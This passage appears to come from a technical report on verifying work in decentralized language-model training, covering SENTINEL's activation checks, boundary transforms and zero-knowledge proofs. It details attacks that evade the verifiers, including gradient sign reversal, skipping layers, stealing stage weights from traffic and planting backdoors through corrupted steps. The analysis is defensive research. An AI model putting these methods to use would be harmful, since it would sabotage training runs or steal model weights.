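The network needs no archive if disputes finish within one transform step, which looks possible for a single batch. Arun and colleagues took about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model, which suggests under two seconds for a 900-million-parameter stage. Yao and colleagues cut the number of dispute rounds to about three by splitting the computation into 12 or more parts each round, although they did not account for network delays. Sending the referee a square matrix of width 8,192 takes 11 seconds, the same as for a transform, and a feed-forward matrix four times as large would miss a 30-second deadline. Sending only one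 row and one column takes a few milliseconds.

The auditor would have to start at once, and would have almost no time to check work done just before a transform. The network could therefore keep the previous step's weights for one more step. Even by the upper estimate, that raises the yearly chance of extraction only to 0.025%. Postponing the next transform until all disputes are settled would be riskier, because an attacker could keep raising disputes to stop the weights from changing.

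Training allows more time for re-checking. Long and colleagues applied a transform every 100 training steps in one of their tests. At the pace of Pluralis-8B, 100 steps would take about an hour and a half, long enough to re-execute a whole weight update.

For longer disputes, the peers that served a stage at the time could keep its old weights. No new peer would receive a copy, and the referee would still need only one honest witness, but the witnesses have to remain available. If each has an even chance of leaving before the dispute, all of them will be gone about once in a thousand cases with ten replicas and one time in eight with three. Storage also limits how long peers can keep the weights. A stage of 900 million weights takes 3.6 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, so saving every version takes 36 gigabytes for five minutes and about 10 terabytes for a full day.

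A dishonest peer can keep its old weights whatever the rules are, so the added risk comes from honest peers, whose archives could be stolen or bought. An attacker that missed a stage at step t could look for a peer that had held it and pay for a copy. Deleting old weights promptly would prevent this, but it would also destroy the evidence needed to re-check past work.

Limiting the referee to one operator keeps the disclosure small, but even a small disclosure can be harmful. A referee that receives the same boundary's complete normalization matrix in two disputes at different times can calculate the bridge matrix exactly. A network would therefore have to split disputes about normalization, skip connections and transforms down to single rows and columns, even when sending the full matrix would be fast enough.

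## Can a stage be checked by watching its activations alone?

Re-execution requires someone who holds the right weights, and boundary transforms make old weights hard to find. SENTINEL (Dolatabadi et al., March 2026) doesn't need the weights because its verifier nodes examine only the signals that pass between stages, so checking a stage doesn't give anyone else its weights.

### Comparing each signal with a running average

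The verifier node behind stage i keeps a running average $m_i$ of the activations it sees there. At training step n, it updates the average to

$$m_i(n)=\beta\,m_i(n-1)+(1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}X_i^{(r)}(n),$$

where $X_i^{(r)}(n)$ is the signal from replica r. With β = 0.9, new signals replace about 90% of the average in 22 steps. The verifier keeps a separate average for activation gradients, with β = 0.8.

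It then measures how far each new signal lies from the average in four ways:

- the mean absolute difference between their coordinates;
- the squared Euclidean distance between them, after rescaling both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1;
- the sign flip ratio, which is the share of coordinates with opposite signs;
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both onto random directions and compares how the projected values are distributed.

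For example, if the average is (2, 3) and the signal is (4, −1), the mean absolute difference is 3 and the sign flip ratio is one half.

The verifier sets its thresholds from experience. For each measure it keeps the distances it accepted over roughly the last 100 steps and finds their quartiles $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$. A new distance Γ raises an alarm if

$$|\Gamma-q_2|\ge k\,(q_3-q_1).$$

The verifier adjusts k to keep the false alarm rate near a chosen level, such as 1%. The rule also flags signals that are too close to the average, so it should catch a lazy peer that sends the average itself.

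False activations from stage 4 also distort the outputs of stages 5 and 6, whose peers did nothing wrong. The first verifier to raise an alarm therefore signals the later ones to ignore that batch. In the backward pass, the verifiers replace the batch's activation gradients with their stored average to keep corrupted gradients from reaching the earlier stages.

The verifier bans a peer immediately if it exceeds a threshold by a factor of 100. Otherwise it bans the peer after five violations, and forgives one violation for every 100 consecutive clean steps. If more than half of a stage's peers fail together, the verifier treats this as a shift in the data or the model and clears them all. This rule depends on most of the stage's peers being honest, which the lemma on random assignment is meant to ensure.

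### What it caught and what it missed

In their main experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on 128 simulated workers, with 16 stages of one layer each and eight replicas per stage. A quarter of the workers in each attacked stage were malicious, and a quarter of those became active at a time. Training lasted 5,000 steps, and the first 1,000 were a warm-up with honest workers only.

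The table gives results on C4, a collection of web text. The F1 score combines precision (the share of accused workers that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious workers that the verifiers caught). Without an attack, the final loss was about 3.82.

| Attack | F1 | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations: every sign reversed | 100% | 3.82 | 4.11 |
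| Activations: 100 steps old | 94% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations: added noise | 88% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients: all ones | 94% | 3.82 | 10.63 |
| Gradients: 100 steps old | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients: noise disguised as normal variation | 88% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients: every sign reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |
| Gradients: 10% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
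| Gradients: 30% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.94 | 3.93 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have wrecked the run, usually within about seven steps, but missed every attack on the signs of activation gradients. None of the missed attacks came close to wrecking the run, which is consistent with Dolatabadi and colleagues' point that attacks that escape detection have limited effect. Still, a rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 raises perplexity by about eight points, from 46 to 54, and Long and colleagues give half a point as an example of a tolerance for treating two models as equivalent.

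The likely reason for the blind spot is that activation gradients from varied text average out to nearly zero. For a gradient g and a stored average m,

$$\lVert -g-m\rVert^2-\lVert g-m\rVert^2=4\,g\cdot m,$$

so when m is close to zero, a gradient and its exact opposite lie equally far from the average. The sign flip ratio is no help either, because an average near zero has no dependable signs. Activations have a larger and steadier average, which makes a reversal obvious.

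More active attackers could do more damage with the same trick. If a quarter of the peers at every stage reverse their gradients and batches take random routes, each stage halves the average gradient that reaches the one before it, leaving about 3% after five stages. The optimizer can scale the weak gradient back up, but this also scales up the noise.

Results on other models were mixed. On a model with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, SENTINEL missed nearly a third of the attackers, for an F1 score of 80%, and the loss ended at 3.71 instead of 3.67. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it caught none of the workers that added noise. It caught all of those that sent old activations, but its precision was only 37.5%. That equals the share of malicious workers in each attacked stage, so a verifier that accused everyone in those stages would have scored the same. Dolatabadi and colleagues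 note that they did little tuning for this model.

SENTINEL was also tested against malicious workers that knew the method, kept their own running average and drifted slowly toward a chosen target. It caught all of them, because an attacker sees only part of the traffic that forms the true average. It also worked when signals were compressed by 96%, which is closer to what home connections require, but it again missed random noise added to activations.

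### How much the convergence theorem promises

The paper supports its experiments with a theorem that training still settles near a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, if every stage has an honest majority and the threshold τ is fixed. The remaining gradient that undetected attackers can cause grows in proportion to τ.

A stationary point is not necessarily a good model. The size of the remaining gradient also depends on how much later stages amplify an error. If each stage can increase an error by 50%, twelve stages can multiply it by about 130.

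The proof also has a gap. It shows that a small enough change to a signal escapes detection, then relies on the converse, that any change that escapes detection is small. Suppose the average is (2, 3) and an honest peer would send (2, 5). A cheat that sends (2, 1) changes the signal by 4, but its Euclidean distance from the average is still 2, the same as the honest signal's. Using four measures makes such substitutions harder for a cheat to find but doesn't rule them out. The experiments are therefore better evidence for SENTINEL than the theorem is, and they cover only the attacks the researchers tried.

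### Passing the check without doing the work

SENTINEL tests whether a signal looks normal for its stage, but it cannot test whether the signal is correct for a particular text, because that requires the stage's weights. A peer can exploit this to get paid for doing less work.

A peer might skip its layers and pass its input on, because the skip connections make a stage's output equal to its input plus whatever the layers add. With boundary transforms, it would first have to multiply the input by its skip matrix. This multiplication takes about 2% of the work of a four-layer stage, based on Avraham and colleagues' count of roughly 12d² weights per layer at width d. Whether the verifier detects this depends on how much the skipped layers normally change the signal. None of the attacks in the SENTINEL paper forwards the input this way.

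A peer could also process one text and return slightly altered copies of the output for the next nine texts. Each copy would look like a genuine output of the stage. The closest experiments suggest some protection, because SENTINEL detected workers that replayed old signals, and for gradients it did so even when the delay was short. But those signals came from earlier training steps, when the model was slightly different, and copies made within one step would not have that mismatch.

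A third possibility is to run a smaller network that is trained to imitate the stage and might give wrong outputs only on rare or difficult text.

Backdoors are even harder to detect. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary training text rarely contains the trigger, so the averages barely change. Dolatabadi and colleagues exclude backdoors from the method's scope and focus on attacks that interrupt training.

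They also don't cover dishonesty when replicas average their updates. A peer could send correct activations and then submit false weights. To address this, the researchers combined SENTINEL with Krum and Bulyan, two methods that limit the influence of outlying updates during averaging. Detection still worked, with F1 scores of 87% and 83%. However, the attacks in that test were on the signals between stages, so the test shows that the defenses can run together but gives little evidence of how well they stop false updates.

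### The coordinator's role

The verifiers must be honest, since a corrupt one could pass false signals or ban its rivals. Dolatabadi and colleagues use the trainers as verifiers because they already relay every signal and the network's coordinator controls them. In their example, a trainer costs $0.154 an hour to rent and a worker costs $1.212. At those prices, the 32 trainers in their test on 128 cloud machines would add about 3% to the bill.

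In their experiments, the researchers also assume that honest machines run the first layer and the last two, because a peer that controls the text or the labels can poison training without sending an abnormal signal. The warm-up requires honest workers at every stage, and the researchers want at least one to stay throughout training. The coordinator therefore holds the full weights, even though its verifiers need none of them.

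When a SENTINEL verifier raises an alarm, the coordinator could re-execute the batch on its own trusted replica of that stage before any peer is removed. This would make SENTINEL more reliable, but the replica would also need to re-execute some batches that raised no alarm. Otherwise, re-execution would never check peers whose false signals look normal.

When there are many trainers, each keeps its own averages, because the trainers don't exchange signals. If one bad worker escapes detection, random routing eventually sends it batches from every trainer, and it can distort all their averages until the verifiers start to accuse honest peers. The trainers do, however, share violation counts through a directory distributed across the network. Avraham and colleagues point out that any admitted peer could write to Agora's version of this directory, so violation counts would need a trainer's signature.

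In Pluralis-13B, peers exchanged signals directly, and there were no trainers to do any of this. SENTINEL's calculations would still work there, but the network would need somewhere else to run them.

Putting trusted relays back would restore the old design and its extra delay. Peers could instead send a copy of each signal to a verifier, but a dishonest peer could send the verifier a correct copy and its neighbor a false signal. To catch this, the receiving peer would have to report what it received, with the sender's signature attached.

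The receiving peer could also run the check, since it sees every signal it needs. But it isn't trusted, and might accuse honest peers or protect an accomplice. The network could require several receivers to agree before banning anyone, but each would see only part of the sender's output, and newcomers would have no history. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave the delegation of trainers to volunteers for future work. Pluralis's list of the research behind Agora includes neither SENTINEL nor boundary transforms.

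### What happens when the weights change

SENTINEL relies on a stage's signals looking roughly the same from one step to the next, but boundary transforms are designed to change those signals' coordinates. In the earlier two-dimensional example, an honest stage first sends (2, 3) and then, after a quarter turn, (−3, 2). A verifier with a stored average of (2, 3) would measure a large error and a changed sign, even though the peer did its work correctly.

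All the stage's replicas would look wrong at once, so the verifier would apply the rule for natural shifts and clear them. But in the published pseudocode, the verifier has already added a violation to each peer's count by then, and clearing the alarm doesn't remove it. After five steps, old values would still make up 59% of the average. A verifier that followed the pseudocode literally could then ban every peer in the stage.

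A verifier could avoid this by starting a new average after each transform, but discarding the history may lead it to accuse honest workers. When Dolatabadi and colleagues set β to zero, so that the verifier kept only the latest average, recall stayed at 100%, but precision fell to 23% and F1 to 37.5%. The final loss was 6.25, compared with 3.83 for the full method. Those scores are consistent with a verifier that accused 104 of the 128 workers to catch 24.

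The experiment is harsher than restarting the verifier at each transform, because its verifier never built up any history. How much history a real verifier could build depends on how often the transforms happen. If they happened every 100 training steps, the verifier would spend about a fifth of the time replacing 90% of its average. If they happened every 30 seconds, at the pace of Pluralis-8B, the coordinates would change about twice per training step.

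Averaging over individual batches instead of whole steps would help, since that run processed about 1,000 text sequences every 30 seconds. But attackers who are active at the restart would contribute to the new average. The coordinator's own replicas could supply clean signals, but the coordinator would then have to keep the full weights.

The other option is to tell the verifier the transform. Averaging is linear, so the verifier can convert its history exactly by replacing $m_i$ with $m_iT$. In the example, (2, 3) becomes (−3, 2), and the honest peer passes.

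Three of the four distance measures depend on the choice of coordinates, so their thresholds may also need adjusting. This is probably a small problem after the first random rotation, which in a wide model spreads every difference almost evenly over the coordinates. The mean absolute difference then depends almost entirely on the Euclidean distance, and the sign flip ratio is close to θ/π, where θ is the angle between the signal and the average. Rotations preserve both distance and angle, so later transforms should barely change the thresholds. However, the measures would overlap more than they did in the experiments and might catch fewer kinds of attack.

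Sharing the transforms weakens the weights' protection. A verifier that keeps them can calculate every bridge matrix at its boundary, and a trainer like Agora's works at all the boundaries. An attacker with access to one trainer's log could join stages no matter when each was copied, so the network would protect the weights no better than plain sharding against that attacker.

A receiving peer is better placed than a separate verifier to check a stage's activations. Long and colleagues already have stage i send each transform to stage i + 1, which can use it to convert both its weights and its stored average, then delete it, without anyone learning anything new.

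Withholding the transform from verifiers may not keep it secret. Let C be the covariance matrix of the signals at a boundary, which records how their coordinates vary together. If the model itself has hardly changed, then after rotations with product B the covariance becomes

$$C'=B^\top C\,B.$$

A verifier can estimate both covariances, C and C′, from ordinary traffic, without seeing the same text twice. If the eigenvalues (the variances along the main directions) are distinct, it can match the directions of C to those of C′ and recover B, except for the sign of each direction. It can often determine the signs from the two averages.

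This is a calculation, and noise or nearly equal eigenvalues could make it fail in practice. But an attacker who held stage i at one time and stage i + 1 at another could try the same method. Random transforms therefore need testing against attacks that use the statistics of real activations, as well as against guessing.

No experiment appears to have combined SENTINEL with boundary transforms, although the same eight researchers wrote both papers. The papers also used different optimizers. SENTINEL trained its models with AdamW, whose running average of squared gradients is no longer valid after a rotation, while the tests of transforms during training used Muon.

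### Copying a stage from its traffic

A verifier that sees what goes into a stage and what comes out has the material to train a copy. For a single weight matrix this takes almost no effort. Suppose that a stage turns (1, 2) into (2, 3) and (1, 0) into (2, 1). Its matrix must be

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

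which is the matrix V from the earlier example. A real stage contains nonlinear steps, so an attacker would train a network of the same shape to reproduce the recorded outputs. It need not recover the original weights, as long as the copy behaves the same way.

The traffic between stages contains plenty of information. Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens a second and sent about 51 numbers per token across each boundary. At that rate, a stage with 900 million weights output as many numbers as it had weights in under two minutes. Activation gradients add more information, since they record how the stage responds to small changes. This volume rules out the possibility that the signals contain too little to learn from, but it doesn't prove that an attacker can find a working copy.

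Frequent transforms give little protection against an observer who sees every boundary. Copies trained on traffic from the same 30 seconds fit together automatically because all the signals share matching coordinates. In that time, Pluralis-8B processed about 5 million tokens, which produced roughly a gigabyte of forward signals per boundary at four bytes per number. An observer who needs more data could align recordings from different periods if it knows or can estimate the transforms.

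The compute an attacker needs depends on how many tokens the copies must process before they work. Training all the stages separately on a tenth of the original number of tokens takes about a tenth of the original compute, which would put the excludability ratio at 0.1. Each copy may learn faster than in normal training because it gets a complete target signal for every token instead of only the next word. But each copy passes its errors to the next, so the attacker would probably have to fine-tune the assembled model.

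Two established techniques resemble this attack, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much work it would take. Layer-wise distillation trains a small network to reproduce a larger one's internal signals, but the person doing it normally owns the larger model, so they can start from its weights and generate as much data as they need. In split learning, a client and a server each hold part of a network. The server sees the client's outputs but usually not its inputs, so its task is harder than that of a verifier that sees both. Long and colleagues' figure of at least 60% doesn't settle the question either, because it is for fine-tuning mismatched weights.

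In SENTINEL as published, the danger of a verifier copying a stage is limited because the coordinator runs the verifiers and already has the weights. The danger becomes serious if independent parties run them, as they must in a network where nobody may hold the full model. Having a different verifier check each boundary would help, since copying a stage requires the signals on both sides of it.

Ordinary peers can be in that position too. An attacker that holds stages 3 and 5 sees what enters and leaves stage 4 for every batch that passes through both of its machines. It also takes part in the transforms at both boundaries, so it can convert all its recordings to the same coordinates. With 15 workers per stage, as in the middle of Pluralis-8B, about one batch in 225 would pass through both machines. At that run's speed, the attacker would need six and a half hours to collect as many numbers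 as stage 4 has weights. If the attacker could train good copies from these recordings, it would need to hold only every second stage.

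## Can a peer prove its work without showing its weights?

A zero-knowledge proof lets a peer convince others that it ran its stage correctly without sending anyone the stage's weights. The checker needs no copy of the stage, so checking doesn't add to R in the extraction formula. The guarantee holds even when every replica of a stage is dishonest. A refereed dispute takes far less computation but needs at least one honest replica. Producing a proof takes much longer than computing the stage's output.

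### Proving one stage

The peer first publishes a commitment $C_i$, a short fingerprint computed from its weights $\theta_i$ and a random number ρ. The commitment is binding, meaning the peer can't later find different weights that match it, and hiding, meaning nobody can learn about the weights from it. A plain hash would be binding, but anyone could use it to check a guess of the weights, so the peer mixes in ρ.

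The peer then runs its stage as usual and sends its output. Finally it produces a proof that it knows some $\theta_i$ and ρ for which

$$C_i=\mathrm{Com}(\theta_i;\rho)\quad\text{and}\quad f_i(X_{i-1};\theta_i)=X_i.$$

A verifier checks the proof using only the commitment, the input and the output.

The commitment fixes the weights but doesn't show that they are useful. A peer can commit to random numbers and still prove that it ran its stage correctly. The network therefore has to tie the first commitment to weights it has agreed on, such as starting weights that anyone can generate from a public seed.

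In this basic form, the verifier sees the activations. The neighboring peers already see them, but an outside verifier could use them to train a copy of the stage. The peers can prevent this by committing to the activations too. Stage i then proves its work for a committed input and output, and stage i + 1 has to use that output commitment for its own input. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes a design that links a model's layers this way, but nobody has built it yet.

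The stage's structure usually stays visible, but this matters little in a network where every peer knows it. Timing could be a bigger problem. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic warns that how long its proof system, FlashProve, takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights.

### Matrix products and lookup tables

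Most of a stage's work is matrix multiplication. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves it with a method called sumcheck, which reduces a whole matrix product to a claim about a single number. Two tokens and the matrix V from the earlier example are enough to show how:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=XV=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

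The verifier knows X and Y but not V. It picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and uses them to blend Y into one number. Combining the rows with coefficients (1 − 3, 3) = (−2, 3) and the columns with coefficients (1 − 2, 2) = (−1, 2) gives −8. The same row coefficients blend the rows of X into (1, −4), and the same column coefficients blend the columns of V into (0, 2). If Y is correct, the products of matching entries in these two lists must add up to −8, and 1 × 0 + (−4) × 2 = −8.

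A verifier that had V could stop here, having made a random linear check. Without V, it needs the peer's help. The peer sends the polynomial

$$g(t)=(1-5t)(2t)=2t-10t^2.$$

As t goes from 0 to 1, the first factor goes from 1 to −4 and the second from 0 to 2, so g(0) + g(1) must equal −8. The verifier checks this, picks another random number, say t = 5, and computes g(5) = −240. It can calculate from X that the first factor is −24, so the second must be 10. That 10 is a blend of V's four entries, with row coefficients (−4, 5) and column coefficients (−1, 2). The peer now only has to prove that the weights it committed to give 10 when blended this way.

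For matrices of width 8,192, the peer sends 13 such polynomials instead of one. A false product passes only if the verifier's random choices hide the error. Sable draws these choices from about $2^{124}$ possible values, so this practically never happens. In a zero-knowledge version, the peer also masks the polynomials and the final number, since both contain some information about V.

Functions such as the exponential have no short formula in this kind of arithmetic. The peer instead uses a public table of inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table. Sable packs each pair into one number $a_j$ and checks, at a random Z, that

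$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{Z-a_j}=\sum_{v}\frac{m(v)}{Z-v},$$

where v runs over the table's entries and m(v) is how often the peer used each one. A pair from outside the table would add a term on the left that nothing on the right could match. Square roots are simpler, because the peer can supply the answer and prove that it fits. To show that 3 is the square root of 11, rounded down, it proves that 3² ≤ 11 < 4².

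### Integers in place of floating-point numbers

These methods calculate in a finite field, the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, where anything larger wraps around. The results are exact and don't depend on the order of the steps, unlike floating-point results on graphics cards. For example, with floating-point numbers of three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, but adding the small numbers first gives 101.

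Solberg therefore converts the model to integers and fixes every rounding rule in advance. The proof's arithmetic wraps around at a prime p, about 2.1 billion, so the conversion has to keep every sum below p. Otherwise, a peer could prove a result that is wrong by p. Wrapping could also let false lookups pass, because p copies of the same false pair would cancel out of the sum. Sable needs 720 billion lookups to prove 16,384 tokens, so it splits them into groups of at most about a billion, which is below p.

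The converted model behaves somewhat differently from the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two agreed on the most likely next token in 86.3% of positions, and conversion raised perplexity by 8.3%. FlashProve also uses an integer model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated by ordinary floating-point software matched that model's first choice at every position. An honest peer running ordinary software would therefore often be unable to prove its work, so the whole network would have to run the integer version, which would also make its replicas' results identical to the last digit.

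### What a proof costs today

The best-known early system for language models is zkLLM, from 2024. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that it takes 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B. *DiFR* (2025) reports that it takes 986 seconds to commit to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model, then 803 seconds for each pass. Two systems from late 2026 are much faster.

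| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One pass | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 1,024 | About 9 s | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s | Yes |

Sable ran on one 96-gigabyte server card and FlashProve on one H100. The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the nine seconds is an average, since the system proves many requests together. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Even so, FlashProve is a large improvement on VerInf, an earlier system that, according to Infobae, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, more than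 5,000 times as long.

Solberg's software computes the same 4,096-token job in 1.86 seconds without a proof. Proving it takes 50 times as long as that, and about 90 times as long as running the job in ordinary 8-bit software. FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times. The estimate of at least 10,000 times by Arun and colleagues is therefore out of date for inference, but proofs still take far more computation than Arun and colleagues' reproducible operators.

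Sable is currently unsuitable for secret weights. Each proof reveals a small random sample of the encoded weights, and after about 19,000 proofs against the same commitment, anyone could reconstruct all the weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but it handles at most 1,024 tokens and works only for mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their weights for each token. Its security also depends on whether its code implements the protocol correctly. Anthropic has machine-checked proofs for the protocol but doesn't promise that the fast software matches the protocol exactly.

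In a pipeline, each peer would prove only its own stage. If Qwen2.5-32B ran as 16 stages of four layers, Sable's proving time would come to about six seconds per stage, and the peers could produce their proofs in parallel. Sable used 37 gibibytes of graphics memory for this model, but the largest layer sets that peak, so using shorter stages wouldn't make the work fit on the 24-gigabyte cards that Pluralis-8B allowed. *NanoZK* (2026) proves models layer by layer, with proofs of under 4 kilobytes for each half of a layer, but it reports times only for models up to 768 numbers wide.

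### Proving a boundary transform

Each boundary transform changes the weights a peer has committed to, so the peer has to publish a new commitment at every transform step and prove that it matches the old weights, correctly transformed. A single permanent commitment to the original weights wouldn't work, because the peer would have to keep the product of all past transforms to use it.

Suppose that stage i ends with the matrix V and stage i + 1 begins with U. Both peers know the transform T, but neither knows the other's weights. They can divide the work by publishing a joint commitment to T. If V′ and U′ are the new matrices, the peers have to prove that

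$$V'=VT,\qquad TU'=U,\qquad TT^{\top}=I.$$

Stage i proves the first equation and stage i + 1 proves the second. The second equation rewrites $U'=T^{-1}U$ to avoid computing an inverse. In the earlier example, multiplying T(1) by U(1) gives U. Either peer can prove the third equation, which shows that T is orthogonal and so has an inverse. Because both peers' proofs refer to the same commitment, the peers can't secretly use different matrices.

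The stage's normalization matrix N and skip matrix Q change as well. Stage i knows the transforms at both of its boundaries, so it can prove these updates alone:

$$T_{i-1}N'=N,\qquad T_{i-1}Q'=Q\,T_i.$$

The identity matrix also satisfies every equation, so both sides still need to contribute randomness. Each side can commit to its own orthogonal matrix before seeing the other's, and the two sides can then prove that T is the product of these matrices.

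All of these equations are matrix products. Proving a matrix product by sumcheck takes little computation because the work grows with the number of entries in the matrices, not with the number of multiplications needed to compute the product. At a width of 8,192, the two input matrices and their product have about 200 million entries in total, while computing the product takes 550 billion multiplications.

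Committing to the new weights takes longer. FlashProve needs 39 minutes to commit to 400 billion parameters, or about six seconds per billion. At that rate, an H100 would spend five of every 30 seconds on new commitments for a stage with 900 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof system for trained models, reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion. Commitments would then take about two minutes per stage, which rules out a transform every 30 seconds. Committing to each matrix separately would save work, because a transform should leave many of a stage's matrices unchanged.

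Rounding also complicates the proof. An orthogonal matrix of whole numbers can only reorder coordinates and flip their signs, a disguise much like the ones that Zhou and colleagues broke. Any other rotation contains fractions, so V′ equals VT only after rounding, and the peer would have to prove that every entry of V′ is within half a unit of the exact value. The proof would also have to include the high-precision copy of the weights that keeps rounding errors from building up, and the numbers in that copy are too large for Sable's field unless the peer splits them.

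None of the proof systems described here proves a boundary transform. Sable has the matrix-product step that such a proof needs, and FlashProve has the hiding commitments, but nobody appears to have tested the construction derived above.

### Proving a training step

During training, the peer also has to prove that it learned correctly. For a product Y = XW, the backward pass takes the gradient G that arrives from the next stage and computes

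$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial X}=GW^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W}=X^{\top}G.$$

The peer sends the first result to the previous stage and uses the second to update W. Both are matrix products, so sumcheck works for them too. Lookup tables cover the derivatives of the nonlinear functions, and the optimizer's square roots and divisions can use the same supply-and-check method.

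Researchers have proved complete training steps, but only for small models or small changes. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early system, Kaizen, which took about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for language models, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that it takes about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion parameters. However, it proves only a form of fine-tuning that changes a small add-on and keeps the original weights fixed.

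Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that no one has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for models with a million or more parameters. This is hard to reconcile with VeriLoRA, or with an earlier system that they cite as handling networks of tens of millions of parameters. They may mean a proof of the actual floating-point calculation, which their own design requires and those systems don't provide.

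Proving full training could take much longer than the training itself. In Pluralis-8B, a typical worker processed more than half a million tokens in each one-minute step. Based on its speed on Qwen2.5-32B, Sable would take roughly half a millisecond per token to prove the forward pass for a stage of 900 million weights. If the backward pass takes twice as long to prove, a proof of that one-minute step would take 12 to 18 minutes on Solberg's graphics card. The peer would also need new commitments to its weights and to both of AdamW's running averages, about 2.7 billion numbers in all. A peer can fold the proofs of individual steps into a single certificate for the whole run, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains.

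A proof can skip the training steps and show only that a finished model reaches a certain score on questions an auditor picks. The computation this requires doesn't depend on the length of training. zkLLMPoT also leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer. Customers could use proofs of this kind to check what they are buying, but a network can't use them to decide which of its peers to pay.

Averaging across replicas should take comparatively little computation to prove, because blending is linear. Suppose one replica holds the weights (2, 1) and another holds (4, 3), so the average is (3, 2). With blend weights (−2, 3), the replicas' blended values are −1 and 1. Their average is 0, which is also the blended value of the averaged weights. Each replica can therefore prove one blended value against its own commitment, and the verifier only has to compare the average of those values with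 the blended value of the averaged weights. If replicas count in proportion to the samples they processed, as in Agora, the verifier also needs a reliable count of those samples. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead rely on devices that record the traffic between machines in a data center. A network of home computers doesn't have such devices.

### Proving a random sample

Proving every task multiplies a peer's work by 50 or more, but the network can instead require proofs for a random sample. If a proof takes k times as long as the task and the network requires proofs for a fraction q of tasks, the total rises to 1 + qk times the ordinary work. With k = 50, the total is 3.5 times the ordinary work if 5% of tasks are sampled, and 1.5 times if 1% are. By the rule for spot checks, a 1% sample also requires a deposit of more than 99 times what a peer saves by faking one task.

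The peer has to commit to its results before it learns which ones it must prove. In training, the network should pick whole optimizer steps for the peer to prove. A proof for one batch covers only that batch's gradient, but the update adds up the gradients of every batch in the step, and the peer could have left out or falsified the others. Proving one step in a hundred would take the Pluralis-8B worker about 7 to 11 seconds of every minute on Solberg's card, not counting the time needed for commitments.

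Sampling can also go further down, to single numbers within a step. If a fraction δ of the entries is wrong, k random checks miss all of them with probability

$$(1-\delta)^k.$$

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose 4,605 checks. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that these checks miss the errors is about $10^{-20}$, but if only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the chance is 63%. Their design would check the floating-point operations themselves by splitting each number into its sign, exponent and digits, which takes about 90 constraints (equations the proof has to satisfy) for every multiplication and addition.

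*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, also works with ordinary floating-point software but allows for rounding. The provider commits to the values at the edges of many small blocks of computation, and the proof shows that each sampled block's output is close enough to what its own committed input should produce. Rounding errors therefore can't build up from block to block. One version, with 153 samples, took 450 seconds for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. Song lists the full zero-knowledge argument as unfinished.

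Song's default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the computation is wrong. That is reasonable for catching a company that swaps in a cheaper model, but in a 20-stage pipeline one stage does about 5% of the work. A peer could skip its stage and stay well under the limit, so the network would have to sample every stage separately. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. So many samples are needed because the provider derives the sample from its own commitment and can try new commitments in private until the sample misses the wrong computation. If an outside party supplies the randomness after the peer commits, 153 samples are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee at the limit of one half.

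Some sampled checks need much less computation but reveal weights. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* follows a random path through the model's neurons and opens the values along it. Committing and verifying take only milliseconds, but each 3.4-megabyte proof includes the weights on that path, so repeated checks would gradually reveal the stage's weights to the verifier.

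Sampling can't guarantee that any particular step was computed honestly. If 1% of steps are sampled for proof, a saboteur who corrupts a single step has a 1% chance of having to prove that step. A backdoor that needs a few hundred corrupted steps is riskier to plant, since the sample would include at least one of 300 such steps about 95% of the time.

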